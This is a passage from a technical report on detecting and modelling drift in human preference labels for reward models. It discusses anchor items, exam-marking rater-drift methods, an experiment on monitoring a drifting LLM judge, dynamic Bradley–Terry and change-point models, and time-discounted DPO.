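At a correlation of 0.05, evidence that looked strong is no longer significant at the 5% level. Collecting more labels from the same forty people would help only a little, because their labels could never carry more information than 40/0.05, or 800, independent ones. To match 1,370 independent labels, the company would need at least 69 annotators.

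This correction can be too severe. It applies in full if different people labelled the two weeks, or if the correlation comes from something that affects an annotator one week but not the next. If the same forty people worked both weeks and the correlation reflects only stable differences between them, those differences cancel when the company compares each annotator with their own earlier rate, and z returns to about 3.4.

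The company can check which case it is in by calculating how much each annotator's agreement rate changed between the two weeks. The standard deviation of these forty changes should be about 9 points if the only noise is chance, and about 17 points if temporary states create a correlation of 0.05 within each week. This calculation requires annotator identities, which is another reason to record them.

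### Causes that annotators share

Averaging over many people removes noise only if their deviations are unrelated. Suppose each annotator's chance of choosing the shorter answer varies by about 10 points from week to week for private reasons, such as poor sleep. The average over 40 annotators varies by about 1.6 points, and the average over 400 varies by about 0.5. But if a tight deadline makes everyone 5 points more likely to choose the shorter answer, the average moves by 5 points whether there are 40 annotators or 4,000.

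Annotation work often falls between these extremes. If the forty annotators work at two sites, and conditions at each site move everyone there up or down by about 5 points, the overall average varies by about 3.5 points. Hiring more people at the same two sites would not reduce that variation.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a common state that pushes choices in one direction shifts the pooled average even when annotators are independent. Correlation between annotators makes this shift harder to estimate but does not make it larger on average.

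Adding labels can make the problem worse for an analyst who looks only at p-values. With enough labels, a temporary shift of 5 points becomes highly statistically significant. The test correctly detects a difference between the two weeks, but the p-value doesn't indicate how long that difference will last.

Agreement between annotators doesn't reliably reveal drift either. If every annotator's chance of choosing the short answer in some comparison rises from 30% to 70%, two annotators will agree 58% of the time both before and after the change.

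A better yardstick is how much past weeks differed when nothing was known to have changed. If labels were independent, the company's weekly agreement rate would have a standard deviation of about one point. If the standard deviation over those past weeks was actually 2.5 points, a five-point drop from one week to the next is only about 1.4 times the typical difference between two weeks. This comparison accounts for shared causes, but only the kinds that occurred during those weeks.

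Even a strong pattern over time can have several explanations. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), different annotators labelled the sentiment of the same tweets. Their agreement, measured by kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.98 when all the labels for a tweet came within a minute and 0.65 when they came more than a day apart. Drifting standards would produce this pattern, but the widely spaced labels also came mostly from later batches, when academic pressure led annotators to spread their work over more days and may have made them less careful. Annotators who worked at the same moment may also have agreed more because they discussed the tweets.

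The timing of a change can narrow down its cause. A new vendor policy should affect many people from the same date, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for shifts like this around known events. A lasting change of standard should remain after a deadline passes or the workload returns to normal, so sometimes the company can only wait and check again.

### Can a richer noise model solve the problem?

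One objection is that existing statistical tools can already handle this, since a reward model can absorb whatever pattern the noise has by including a parameter for each annotator's reliability or effects for particular comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues regard this as the strongest form of the standard view, and they accept that such models are often appropriate. For example, if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it.

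The main reply is that different kinds of inconsistency call for different responses. A developer should discard a rating that reflects no preference, and fix the interface if annotators misunderstand the task. If an annotator's choice depends on how the question is worded, the developer should be careful about applying it elsewhere. If a model represents all of these as different amounts of noise, the developer can't tell from it which remedy to use. This is a good argument for finding out why labels vary, although a richer model could still help with that.

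In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These results are a problem for models that assume noise averages out. They are weaker evidence against richer models, which could allow an annotator's strictness and consistency to be related. Because the comparison is between different people, it does not show that any one person's ratings moved in a particular direction over time.

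A more serious problem for the objection is that suitable data is lacking. A model with parameters for both noise and drift would fit the two histories of the forty annotators equally well. If its designer assumed that noise levels could change but standards could not, the fall from 70% to 65% would appear as noise, which in the Bradley–Terry model means smaller feature weights. If the designer assumed instead that only standards could change, the same fall would appear as drift.

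Saravanan and colleagues showed a similar problem in a simulation. For each comparison, a program had to choose whether to treat disagreement as noise, personalise the model for different users, or ask for more information. With 512 anonymous labels per comparison, it did little better than guessing. It became reliable only when it also had labels from annotators who judged the same comparison twice and from annotators who could abstain.

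## Asking the same questions again

The company can rule out virtual drift by sending old comparisons to its annotators again. The prompts and responses stay the same, so P(x) has not changed, and new topics, a better policy or closer pairs cannot explain a different answer. If annotators used to choose the long answer in 60% of these comparisons and now choose it in 50%, either P(y | x) has changed or the difference is noise.

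Anchor items, or anchors, are comparisons that a company keeps for this purpose. The best-developed methods for using them come from exam marking, and the most thorough recent experiment used AI judges, so the value of anchors for human preference labels is partly inferred.

### Rescoring old exam papers

When an exam board reuses an essay question, it needs to know whether this year's raters score it the same way last year's did. To check, the board has this year's raters rescore a sample of last year's papers, which is called trend scoring. If the scoring has drifted badly, the board may have to drop the question.

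Comparing the average score before and after can mislead when papers are picked by their original scores, as boards often do to make sure that rare scores appear in the sample. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an extreme example in which the second score is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever the first one was. Although the raters behave identically in every case, the change in the average depends on the mix of first scores. If half the papers first scored 2, the average stays at 1.5 and nothing seems to have changed. If 90% first scored 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the raters look stricter. If only 20% did, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they look more lenient.

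Preference labels can produce the same illusion. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) uses tables with only two possible scores, which could also stand for choosing the long or the short answer. In the paper's example, 80% of first labels would then be "long". A second label from the same period would match 90% of the "long" labels and 60% of the "short" ones.

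Suppose a company draws 100 comparisons labeled "long" and 100 labeled "short", and has annotators judge them again a year later. If nothing has changed, 10 of the "long" labels become "short" and 40 of the "short" labels become "long". The share choosing the long answer rises from 50% to 65%, and McNemar's test gives a false positive, with a z of 4.2.

Agreement statistics have the same weakness. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 0.53 in this example if 70% of the sampled labels are "long", 0.50 if 80% are, and 0.41 if 90% are. The odds ratio is 13.5 in all three samples. It divides the odds of a second "long" after a first "long" (9 to 1) by the odds after a first "short" (2 to 3). McClellan and colleagues note that it is unclear how best to use the odds ratio with more than two scores, but a pairwise label has only two possible values. They also warn that poorly chosen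 papers can leave a test with almost no chance of finding a real change.

In *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022), Donoghue, McClellan and Hess tried reweighting the sample to match the original mix of scores. This corrects the expected value of each statistic, but the usual significance thresholds may still be wrong. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend a different analysis, which requires some papers to have been scored twice on the original occasion. The analyst takes all papers that first received a given score, compares their second scores from last year with their new scores from this year, and combines the results across the original scores. In the preference example, the company would check whether "long" labels still repeat 90% of the time and "short" ones 60%.

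Donoghue and Sgammato tested both analyses in a large simulation with samples of 50 to 1,000 papers. The ordinary paired test raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of papers at each score. The version that compares like with like had an average false alarm rate of about 2%, regardless of how the papers were chosen. Its best variant detected 79% of changes on average, but it often missed smaller changes when the sample had 50 papers.

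A company avoids this bias by relabeling all its anchors, whatever their first labels were. But the bias returns if the company chose the anchors because of their first labels and also uses those labels as its baseline.

### Estimating each rater's severity

An average over all raters does not show which of them changed. Exam researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model for this, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives as

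log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ_n − δ_i − λ_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that rater j gives student n a score of k on question i. The student's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is δ, the rater's severity is λ, and τ_k reflects how hard it is to move from a score of k − 1 to k. Increasing a rater's severity by 1 divides the odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores by 2.7. Researchers now also apply the model to AI raters, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does with their scores of summaries.

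To allow for drift, an analyst can replace λ_j with λ_jt, a separate severity for each rater in each period. With few scores per period, these estimates jump about. A further extension assumes that severity usually changes slowly:

λ_jt ~ Normal(λ_{j,t−1}, σ_j)

Each period's severity starts from the previous period's, and σ_j measures how much rater j's severity tends to change between periods. A stable rater has a σ_j close to zero.

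The model requires raters to score some of the same essays. If each rater marks different essays, low scores could mean a strict rater or weak essays. This was a problem in the Advanced Placement English exam, which American high-school students take, because each essay received only one rating. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues addressed it with benchmark essays in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007). A panel of experienced raters agreed on a score for each benchmark essay, and the other raters then received copies during live marking.

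Fixed items can also keep the whole scale constant. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated its scale from human ratings of hate speech, then kept those values fixed and estimated only the severity and score thresholds of AI raters. A company could similarly fix the scale using its early labels and estimate only what has changed since.

These methods detect some kinds of drift more easily than others. In simulations reported in *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001), they usually identified raters who began to bunch their scores in the middle of the scale or spread them to its ends, if the effect was at least moderate. They detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when those effects were very large. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) applied such methods to real scores from the 2002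 Advanced Placement English exam. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate as the marking went on, and others began to use the score categories differently.

### From severity to trade-offs

A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two items, so it is the wrong thing to track in pairwise labels. Bramley explains in *Paired comparison methods* (2007) that British exam boards adopted paired comparisons partly for this reason. Examiners from different boards can compare scripts without first agreeing on how good a script must be to earn a grade.

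The model for preference labels therefore needs weights that vary over time. For length, it could be

log odds(A preferred to B) = (s_A − s_B) + γ_jt · (ℓ_A − ℓ_B)

Here s is a response's score under the original standard, ℓ is its length in hundreds of words, and γ_jt is the change, by period t, in how annotator j values length. Suppose the longer answer in an anchor has 400 more words than the other and used to win 60% of the time. If γ is −0.1, the log odds fall by 0.4 and the longer answer now wins 50% of the time. The analyst can add a similar term for friendliness or caution, and let each γ change slowly from one period to the next, as λ did above.

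Severity cancels only if the judges agree on what they are comparing. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) write in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that individual biases stop mattering so long as judges work from shared criteria. Bramley describes a partial check. The model predicts a probability for each choice, so an analyst can add up how surprising each judge's choices were. A judge with many surprising choices may have a different idea of what makes a script good.

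A company could calculate this for every annotator each month, but it should keep the scores s fixed at their original values. If it re-estimated the scores from each month's labels, and all forty annotators had shifted in the same direction, the new scores would reflect that shift and nobody's choices would look surprising.

### An experiment with AI judges

*Who Drifted* tests whether anchors can show what caused an alarm. Many companies use a language model as a judge to score their product's responses, and they investigate when the average falls. But the judge's provider may update it without notice, so a lower average can mean either a worse product or a harsher judge.

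The system in the paper has two monitors. The main one checks for a fall in quality. A cheap AI judge scores every response, and a stronger judge also scores about 30% of them. The other monitor uses a fixed set of 200 human-rated responses, called anchors. After every fifth response in the stream, the stronger judge scores one randomly chosen anchor. A change in the product can't affect the anchors, so if their scores shift by more than chance would explain, the stronger judge has changed.

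The anchor monitor is an e-process, the running bet described earlier. If y is the judge's score for an anchor and h is the human rating, both between 0 and 1, it calculates

g = (y − h + 1) / 2

and compares g with q, the average of g when the original judge scored all the anchors. The judge doesn't have to agree with people, as long as its average gap from them stays the same. A bet that the judge has become harsher pays 1 + λ(q − g) per dollar, where λ is a stake chosen from earlier results. If the judge is unchanged, the average payout is exactly $1. With five criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, and an alarm follows when any of them turns $1 into $100. Each has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so by luck, which limits the total false alarm rate to 10%.

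A simple rule then assigns the blame:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main one, or up to W responses after it, the verdict is "judge".
- If only the main monitor raises an alarm, or the anchor monitor follows more than W responses later, the verdict is "system".

The waiting period W matters because a harsher judge also lowers the scores in the main stream, so the main monitor may raise its alarm first. Without a waiting period, the drop would be wrongly attributed to the product. If the product and the judge both change, the verdict is "judge", because the main alarm can't be trusted until someone has checked the judge.

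The experiments used 1,498 responses from HelpSteer2 and 1,498 summaries of online posts from the TL;DR dataset. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. Each condition had 60 runs. The paper tested two real changes to the judge and an artificial one that lowered all scores by 0.25. In one real change, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer and more lenient model, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the other, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when in doubt.

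The anchor monitor detected the new model in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and the rule never attributed the change to the product. This last result is weak evidence for the rule, because the main monitor tested only for falling scores and a lenient judge raises them. The stricter prompt was a harder test. In 120 runs on HelpSteer2, half of which also had a worse product, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product alone 29 times with a W of 50 and 10 times with a W of 300. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more, the corresponding counts were 5 and 0.

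The paper also applies two older methods to the same anchor scores. One is a z-test on a rolling window, repeated after every new score at the 5% level, which the paper describes as standard industry practice. The other is a Page–Hinkley test, with a threshold set on 60 separate streams that contained no change. The detection rates below exclude alarms that came before the change.

| Dataset and method | Streams with a false alarm | New model detected | Stricter prompt detected | Median delay for stricter prompt |
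|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 370 items |
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 138 items |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 530 items |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% | 100% | 205 items |
| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% | 72 items |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% | 248 items |

The z-test detected changes quickly because it raised alarms readily, often when nothing had changed. Page–Hinkley raised few false alarms but missed most of the subtle changes.

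The method failed when there were too few anchors and they were scored too rarely. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 responses, the anchor monitor needed about 420 items to detect the artificial change on HelpSteer2, compared with 120 in the full design. The main monitor usually detected the change first. In runs where only the judge had changed, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and one score for every five responses, it made this mistake in 0 and 5 runs, respectively. This comparison changed both the number of anchors and how often they were scored, but frequency alone makes a large difference. With 200 anchors, scoring one after every twentieth response instead of every fifth raised the detection delay for the stricter prompt on HelpSteer2 from 430 to 830 items.

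### What carries over to people

The basic logic carries over, since a new policy cannot alter an old comparison. So does the rule for assigning blame, with the company's weekly agreement rate serving as the main monitor. If that rate falls while the anchor results stay the same, the comparisons have probably changed. If both change, the annotators probably have.

Here too, one monitor can raise an alarm before the other. The company gets 2,000 ordinary labels a week and would get far fewer anchor labels, so the weekly labels will often trigger an alarm first. The company should then wait until it has enough anchor labels to detect a change, which could take weeks, before it concludes that its annotators are unchanged.

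Unlike an AI judge, which starts each call afresh, people remember earlier comparisons. Bramley points out that human judges are likely to recognise scripts they have already seen, although the statistical model treats every comparison as independent. An annotator who remembers an earlier choice may repeat it, which would hide a change of standard. In the EvalGen study, one participant gave grades they did not believe in to stay consistent with their earlier ones.

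Forty annotators can change at different times and in different directions, unlike an AI judge, which changes all at once when it is updated. Anchor questions also don't remove noise, such as the effects of a stressful month, so the company should keep asking them after an alarm.

The changes in the experiment were mostly in severity. On HelpSteer2, the stricter prompt lowered average scores on four of five criteria by 0.04 to 0.15. If annotators became stricter in the same way, the change would cancel out in their pairwise choices, and no set of anchors could reveal it.

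The company also lacks an outside standard. *Who Drifted* checks an AI judge against human ratings, but the company wants to check the humans, so its only baseline is what its annotators chose before. Human annotators are also more expensive than an AI judge. In the paper, a call to the strong judge costs about 0.16 cents, whereas an annotator has to read a prompt and two responses, and every anchor takes the place of a new comparison.

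### An anchor programme for the company

Exam boards have long hidden test items among real work. Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016), in *Marking consistency metrics*, describe the usual method in England. Before marking begins, senior examiners choose some students' answers and settle on a mark for each. These "seeds" typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, and the examiner does not know when they will appear. Most boards that mark on screen still do this, according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) by Ofqual, England's exam regulator.

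The company could start with 200 anchors and give each of its forty annotators five a week, which is 10% of their work. Every anchor then gets one new label a week. If the company passes each set of five to a different annotator every week, nobody sees the same anchor twice in 40 weeks.

A change in the weight raters give a feature shows up only in comparisons where the responses differ on that feature. To test for a change in length preference, the company needs pairs in which one response is much longer and the other is better in some other way. Pairs with close results are best, because a small change in weights moves a 50:50 split about five times as far as a 95:5 split.

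Easy items are poor anchors for this reason. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* selected three CIFAR-10H annotators because their accuracy changed, and two of them had passed the attention checks. Rhead and colleagues similarly warn that seeds with perfect agreement may be useless, for instance if they are all blank answers. They note that seeds examiners often get wrong can be good at exposing problems.

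Each annotator's weekly set could contain two comparisons that trade length against accuracy, one that trades friendliness against accuracy, one that trades caution against helpfulness, and one that has a clear winner and answers of equal length. That makes 80 length anchors. At the start, annotators should slightly prefer the longer answer in half of them and the shorter answer in the other half. The table shows how often annotators would choose the longer answer in each half, and the better answer in the clear cases, if the two answers in each length anchor differ by 400 words.

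| What has happened | Longer answer ahead | Longer answer behind | Clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 35% | 95% |
| A new policy writes closer responses | 65% | 35% | 95% |
| A fifth of labels become random | 62% | 38% | 86% |
| A hundred extra words count for 0.1 less | 55% | 27% | 95% |

When raters become careless, every result moves towards 50%, but when their view of length changes, both groups of length anchors move in the same direction and the clear cases stay the same.

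The company will need some early labels to find close comparisons, but it should not use those labels as its baseline. If it picks comparisons because eight of ten annotators chose the long answer, some of those results will be partly due to luck. The next round will tend to be less one-sided, which would look like drift towards short answers. The company can avoid this by collecting new labels for the chosen anchors and using those as the baseline.

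**Time needed to detect a change.** The change in the last row lowers the overall share choosing the longer answer on the length anchors from 50% to 41%. By the earlier window-size formula, the company needs about 430 labels on each side of the change for an 80% chance of detecting it, or five to six weeks of length anchors. If temporary states create a correlation of 0.05 between an annotator's labels, it would need about 11 weeks. Without that correlation, a change twice as large would take only a week or two to detect. The 200 anchors are enough to confirm or rule out a suspected change within a few months, but too few to give early warning.

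**Hiding the anchors.** Anchors should look like any other comparison. The software should show the two responses in random order. It should also place anchors at different points in a session, because an annotator's judgments may depend on what they have just read. The annotators of *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* could not settle whether seeing a phrase repeatedly makes it more annoying. One thought it did, but that person's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat. The paper suggests varying how many examples people read before the items whose labels will be used.

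Experienced annotators can also tell that a comparison is old when the prompt is about last year's election or they recognise the style of a retired model. Exam boards have less trouble with this because their seeds come from the same exam as the other scripts.

The company should also avoid using the results as exam boards do. According to Ofqual, an examiner who misses a seed by a wide margin may have to stop and retrain, and the board may correct their earlier marks. This makes sense when senior examiners have agreed on the right mark. If the company corrected annotators this way on close trade-offs, they would learn to give the old answer whenever they suspected a test. The anchors would then look stable while the other labels drifted.

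**Replacing the anchors.** Anchors become less useful as annotators recognise them and their facts go out of date. If the company replaced them all at once, it could not tell whether a change in the labels came from a new standard or from the new questions. It could instead replace 20 every three months and have annotators label the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks. The remaining 180 would show whether standards were shifting while the company collected baseline labels for the new anchors.

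It would also help to label another 40 anchors at the start and label them again only after a year. If choices on these have changed but choices on the regular anchors have not, familiarity with the regular anchors has probably hidden some drift.

### Finding the cause with a crossed design

Suppose the anchors show that annotators now prefer shorter answers, but in the same quarter the company also hired twenty new annotators, issued a new guideline and updated the policy that generates responses. To separate these causes, it can test every combination of old and new annotators, guidelines and responses, which gives eight conditions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) used a much larger crossed design, in which every AI judge scored every essay repeatedly, producing over 100,000 scores. It describes this as impossible with human raters, but eight conditions are feasible.

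The table gives invented results for the share of labels that favour the longer answer.

| Annotators | Guideline | Old responses | New responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | Old | 60% | 55% |
| Stayed | New | 58% | 53% |
| Newcomers | Old | 59% | 54% |
| Newcomers | New | 47% | 42% |

The new responses lower the share by 5 points in every row, which is virtual drift. The new guideline lowers it by 2 points among annotators who stayed and by 12 among newcomers, who read it as a much stronger instruction to be brief. Averaging the two groups would give a drop of 7 points and hide this difference. The company should look at how it trained the newcomers before it discards any labels.

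With 100 labels in each condition, 800 in total, the company could compare 400 labels under the old guideline with 400 under the new one. If the labels are independent, that is usually enough to detect a difference of about ten points. Detecting a difference of the same size in how the guideline affects two groups takes about four times as many labels. Comparisons between newcomers and the rest are also limited by having only twenty people on each side, however many labels each person gives.

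The guideline is the difficult factor to vary, because people can't easily forget a new one after working under it. The best time to run the experiment is therefore when the guideline comes out. The company could give it to a random half of each group immediately and to the other half two weeks later.

When annotators who stayed relabel old responses under the old guideline, their choices also need to be compared with their own earlier labels for the same anchors. If the labels differ, the cause can't be the newcomers, the guideline or the policy. The remaining explanation is a change in the annotators themselves, and only later repeats can show whether it will last.

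### What anchors miss

An anchor set covers only the subjects someone put in it. In an earlier example, agreement on medical questions fell from 70% to 40%. If medical questions make up 5% of the anchors, as they do of the prompts, the set has ten of them, and the company would need about four weeks to notice the drop. If the set has no medical questions, the company would never notice. The anchors in *Who Drifted* have the same weakness, because the monitor pools all topics and is less likely to detect a judge that has changed on only one of them. A version of the paper's main monitor that pooled all topics never detected a slight fall in quality in a single topic, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the responses.

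More anchors per topic would help, but new uses are a harder problem. When the company launches its coding product, it has no old programming comparisons of the new kind to repeat, so it can use anchors to detect changes there only from the day it adds anchors of that kind.

The original labels also reflect the old standard. If annotators learn to spot factual errors they used to miss, their choices on the anchors will move away from the baseline, just as they would if the annotators had become worse. *Who Drifted* recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time to reflect the current standard. The company should keep the old labels too. Otherwise each refresh could hide part of a slow drift, much as a detector does when it compares each week only with the week before.

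Anchors also provide little evidence about whether annotators share a meaning of "helpful", the problem that Ghafouri and colleagues raised. If the more informative answer in every anchor is also the more supportive one, annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative and those who take it to mean supportive will choose the same answers this year and next, so they will look consistent and in full agreement. An anchor that sets an informative answer against a supportive one would show that they disagree, but not why, since they might have noticed different mistakes. To find out, the company would have to ask them how they understand the word, and ask again later.

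## Modelling changing preferences and deciding what to do with old labels

Suppose the anchors confirm that the annotators' standard has changed. The company still has a year of labels from before the change, about 104,000 of them, and must decide how much weight to give them. Models that allow preferences to change over time can help it estimate the current standard and date the change, but they can't determine whether its language model should follow that standard.

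### Scores that change over time

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives each item one permanent score. A time-dependent version lets the score vary:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = σ(s_A(t) − s_B(t))

Much of this work concerns sport, where teams improve and decline. Fitting a separate model to each week's matches often fails because there are too few of them. Bong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, solve this by borrowing results from neighbouring weeks. To estimate the scores at time t, they minimise

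Σ W((t_m − t)/h) · [−log σ(s_winner − s_loser)]

The sum runs over all matches, and t_m is the date of match m. W is a kernel, here a function such as a bell curve that gives the most weight to matches close to t. The bandwidth h sets how quickly that weight falls for matches further from t.

A wider bandwidth reduces chance error but makes the estimate lag further behind changes. Suppose the company's agreement rate falls by a quarter of a percentage point a week, and the company estimates the current rate by averaging recent weeks. An estimate from the latest week alone has no lag and a chance error of about one point. Averaging the latest four weeks gives a lag of 0.4 points and a chance error of 0.5. With twenty weeks, the chance error falls to 0.2, but the lag grows to 2.4 points.

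The best bandwidth narrows slowly as data accumulates. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023) show in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* that the best bandwidth for their estimator halves only when there are 32 times as many comparisons. Their method also weights results by date, but then treats them as votes that pass from losers to winners, and scores each team by its long-run share of the votes. This takes less computation than maximising a likelihood, and adding a new result requires only a quick update.

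Both methods assume that scores change smoothly. If a new guideline changes the standard overnight, a smoother will spread the jump over several weeks, and the company will see what looks like gradual drift.

### Dating sudden changes

Change point detection makes the opposite assumption, that scores stay constant for a while and then jump. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, look back over a complete record of comparisons and divide it into periods. They choose the division that minimises

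Σ L(period) + q · (number of periods)

L(period) is the loss of the best Bradley–Terry model for that period alone, and q is a penalty added for each period. Without the penalty, the method could always improve the fit by cutting the record into smaller pieces. Dynamic programming finds the best division without trying every combination, and a second step searches around each change point to place it more precisely.

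Li and colleagues prove that the method finds the right number of changes, with high probability, if the signal is strong enough. If any two items can be compared, the number of comparisons between changes, multiplied by the squared size of the change, must exceed a threshold that grows roughly with the square of the number of items. The threshold is higher when there are more changes, or pairs in which one item is almost always preferred.

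In simulations, the method found the right number of changes in every trial. With 100 items and three changes in 8,000 comparisons, the largest error in placing a change averaged about 12 comparisons. But these changes were drastic, such as reversing the entire ranking. The method also divided games between 24 NBA teams from 1980 to 2016 into eight periods. One boundary falls in 1998, when Michael Jordan retired from the Chicago Bulls. The fitted scores give the Bulls a 62% chance of beating the San Antonio Spurs in the period before it and 11% in the period after.

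Han and Lee (2024), in *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, add covariates, which are measured characteristics of the items:

s_i = α_i + z_i · b

Here z_i lists the characteristics of item i, b gives their weights, and α_i is whatever the weighted characteristics don't explain. The penalty comes from the minimum description length principle, under which the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. Each period adds log T to the penalty for recording its date, where T is the total number of comparisons, plus half the logarithm of the period's length for every parameter.

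Under this penalty, a model with more parameters per period needs more labels to justify adding a period. Suppose the company's agreement rate drops suddenly from 70% to 65%. If the model has one parameter per period, the improvement in fit exceeds the penalty for a second period once there are three weeks of labels on each side of the drop. If each period has 20 parameters and the same change affects only one of them, about 18 weeks of labels are needed on each side.

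On the NBA games, Han and Lee found nine change points instead of seven, including one around Jordan's first retirement. They report a loss of about 8,000, compared with 8,880 for the earlier method. The lower loss is weak evidence that the covariates help. These were each team's average salary, three-point percentage and rebounds over the whole period. Because every team also has its own α_i, the models with and without covariates can produce the same team scores, so the lower loss must come from the choice of change points or from differences in fitting. Han and Lee's method also did better in simulations without covariates, finding the right number of changes in 96% to 100% of trials, compared with 69% to 93% for the earlier method.

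### When almost every response is new

The NBA has the same teams year after year, but most AI responses appear in only one comparison. This is a problem because Bong and colleagues show that their estimator has a unique solution only if, however you divide the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one from the other. Smoothing can help when teams didn't play each other this week but did last month, but no bandwidth can connect two responses to the rest if they were compared only with each other. In that case, the winner's best-fitting score is infinitely far above the loser's.

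Covariates solve this only if the company also drops α_i, which it can't estimate from a single comparison. That leaves the feature model from earlier, with weights that depend on the date:

log odds(A preferred to B at time t) = w(t) · (f(A) − f(B))

The company now has to estimate one weight per feature, however many responses there are. It can smooth w(t) or search it for change points. One useful feature is the score from a frozen copy of the old reward model. If annotators become careless, the weight on that score should shrink. If they come to prefer shorter answers, the weight on length should become negative.

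The disadvantage is that the model can only represent changes in features someone has measured. If annotators start to dislike flattery but the model includes only accuracy and length as features, the change may appear as noise, or as a change in the weight of length if flattering answers tend to be long.

A model could also infer the current standard from examples. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes giving a model some recent comparisons as context, so that it can adapt without retraining. It finds that choices alone are not enough for this, and proves that adding people's response times makes it possible to recover the parameters of their reward function. To use this method, the company would have to record response times and take its examples from annotators whose standard it wanted to follow.

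### Discounting old labels

A simpler approach is to keep the ordinary loss and count old labels for less. Tian and colleagues trace this exponential weighting in sport to a 2011 paper by McHale and Morton. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, apply it to language models in a method called non-stationary direct preference optimization (NS-DPO). The loss is

L(θ) = −Σ γ^(T − t − 1) · log σ(r_θ(x, chosen) − r_θ(x, rejected))

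Here T is the current date, t is the label's date and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As in standard DPO, r_θ comes from the policy itself. The newest labels have a weight of 1, and with a weekly discount factor of 0.95, labels 20 weeks older have a weight of 0.95^20, or about 0.36.

The table shows how much information the company would lose with different discounts, and how quickly the scores would reflect a change in standard. The third column gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be as informative as a year of discounted labels, assuming the standard didn't change during that year. The last column uses the example of the two answers about the sky. It assumes that 80% of annotators prefer the long answer for a year and that the share then drops suddenly to 40%, and gives the time from the drop until the short answer gets the higher score.

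| Weekly discount | Weight of a 20-week-old label | Equivalent labels, if nothing changed | Weeks until the short answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 104,000 | 156 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 68,000 | 26 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 38,000 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 1% | 18,000 | 7 |

Even a discount that gives up a third of the information takes half a year to reverse this preference.

Son and colleagues also prove an upper bound on NS-DPO's regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best policy for current preferences. The proof covers a simple class of policies, in which the log probability of a response is linear in its features, apart from a normalising constant. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The usual bound for standard methods with unchanging preferences shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes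 only four times as much. The NS-DPO bound also grows with the square root of the total drift, which is measured as path length, so a standard that moves away and returns still counts as having drifted.

Calculating the discount that gives this guarantee requires a known upper limit on the drift. A company that doesn't know how much its annotators' standard has moved would have to try several discounts on recent labels, which works only if it trusts those labels.

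The experiments used Llama 2 7B and simulated drift over 100 time steps. For sudden drift, Son and colleagues labelled 10,000 comparisons with one reward model, PairRM, before a change point and with another, ArmoRM, after it. They varied the share of comparisons on which the two models disagreed from 50% to 100%. In another dataset, the labels switched from being based on a helpfulness score to a safety score. When most comparisons conflicted and the change came late, NS-DPO predicted current preferences more accurately than standard DPO, by up to about 20 percentage points. When 70% or fewer conflicted, the two methods performed about equally well.

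The gradual-drift experiments started with survey answers from the United States and moved step by step towards those from Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO's accuracy stayed above 60%, while standard DPO's was around 55%. Adding the time step to each prompt, so that standard DPO could learn the change by itself, made no meaningful difference. On the helpfulness and safety data, NS-DPO had an advantage of more than 10 points when the change was gradual. With no drift, NS-DPO matched standard DPO.

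These results show that discounting works when preferences change drastically. They are less relevant to the company, because annotators would need to reverse their view on only about one comparison in eight to produce its five-point drop in agreement. For the sudden switch from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues also used the known date of the change to set the discount. For a change at step 51, their formula gives a γ of about 0.91, so labels from before the change get less than 1% of the newest labels' weight. A company that knew the date this precisely could leave the old labels out instead.

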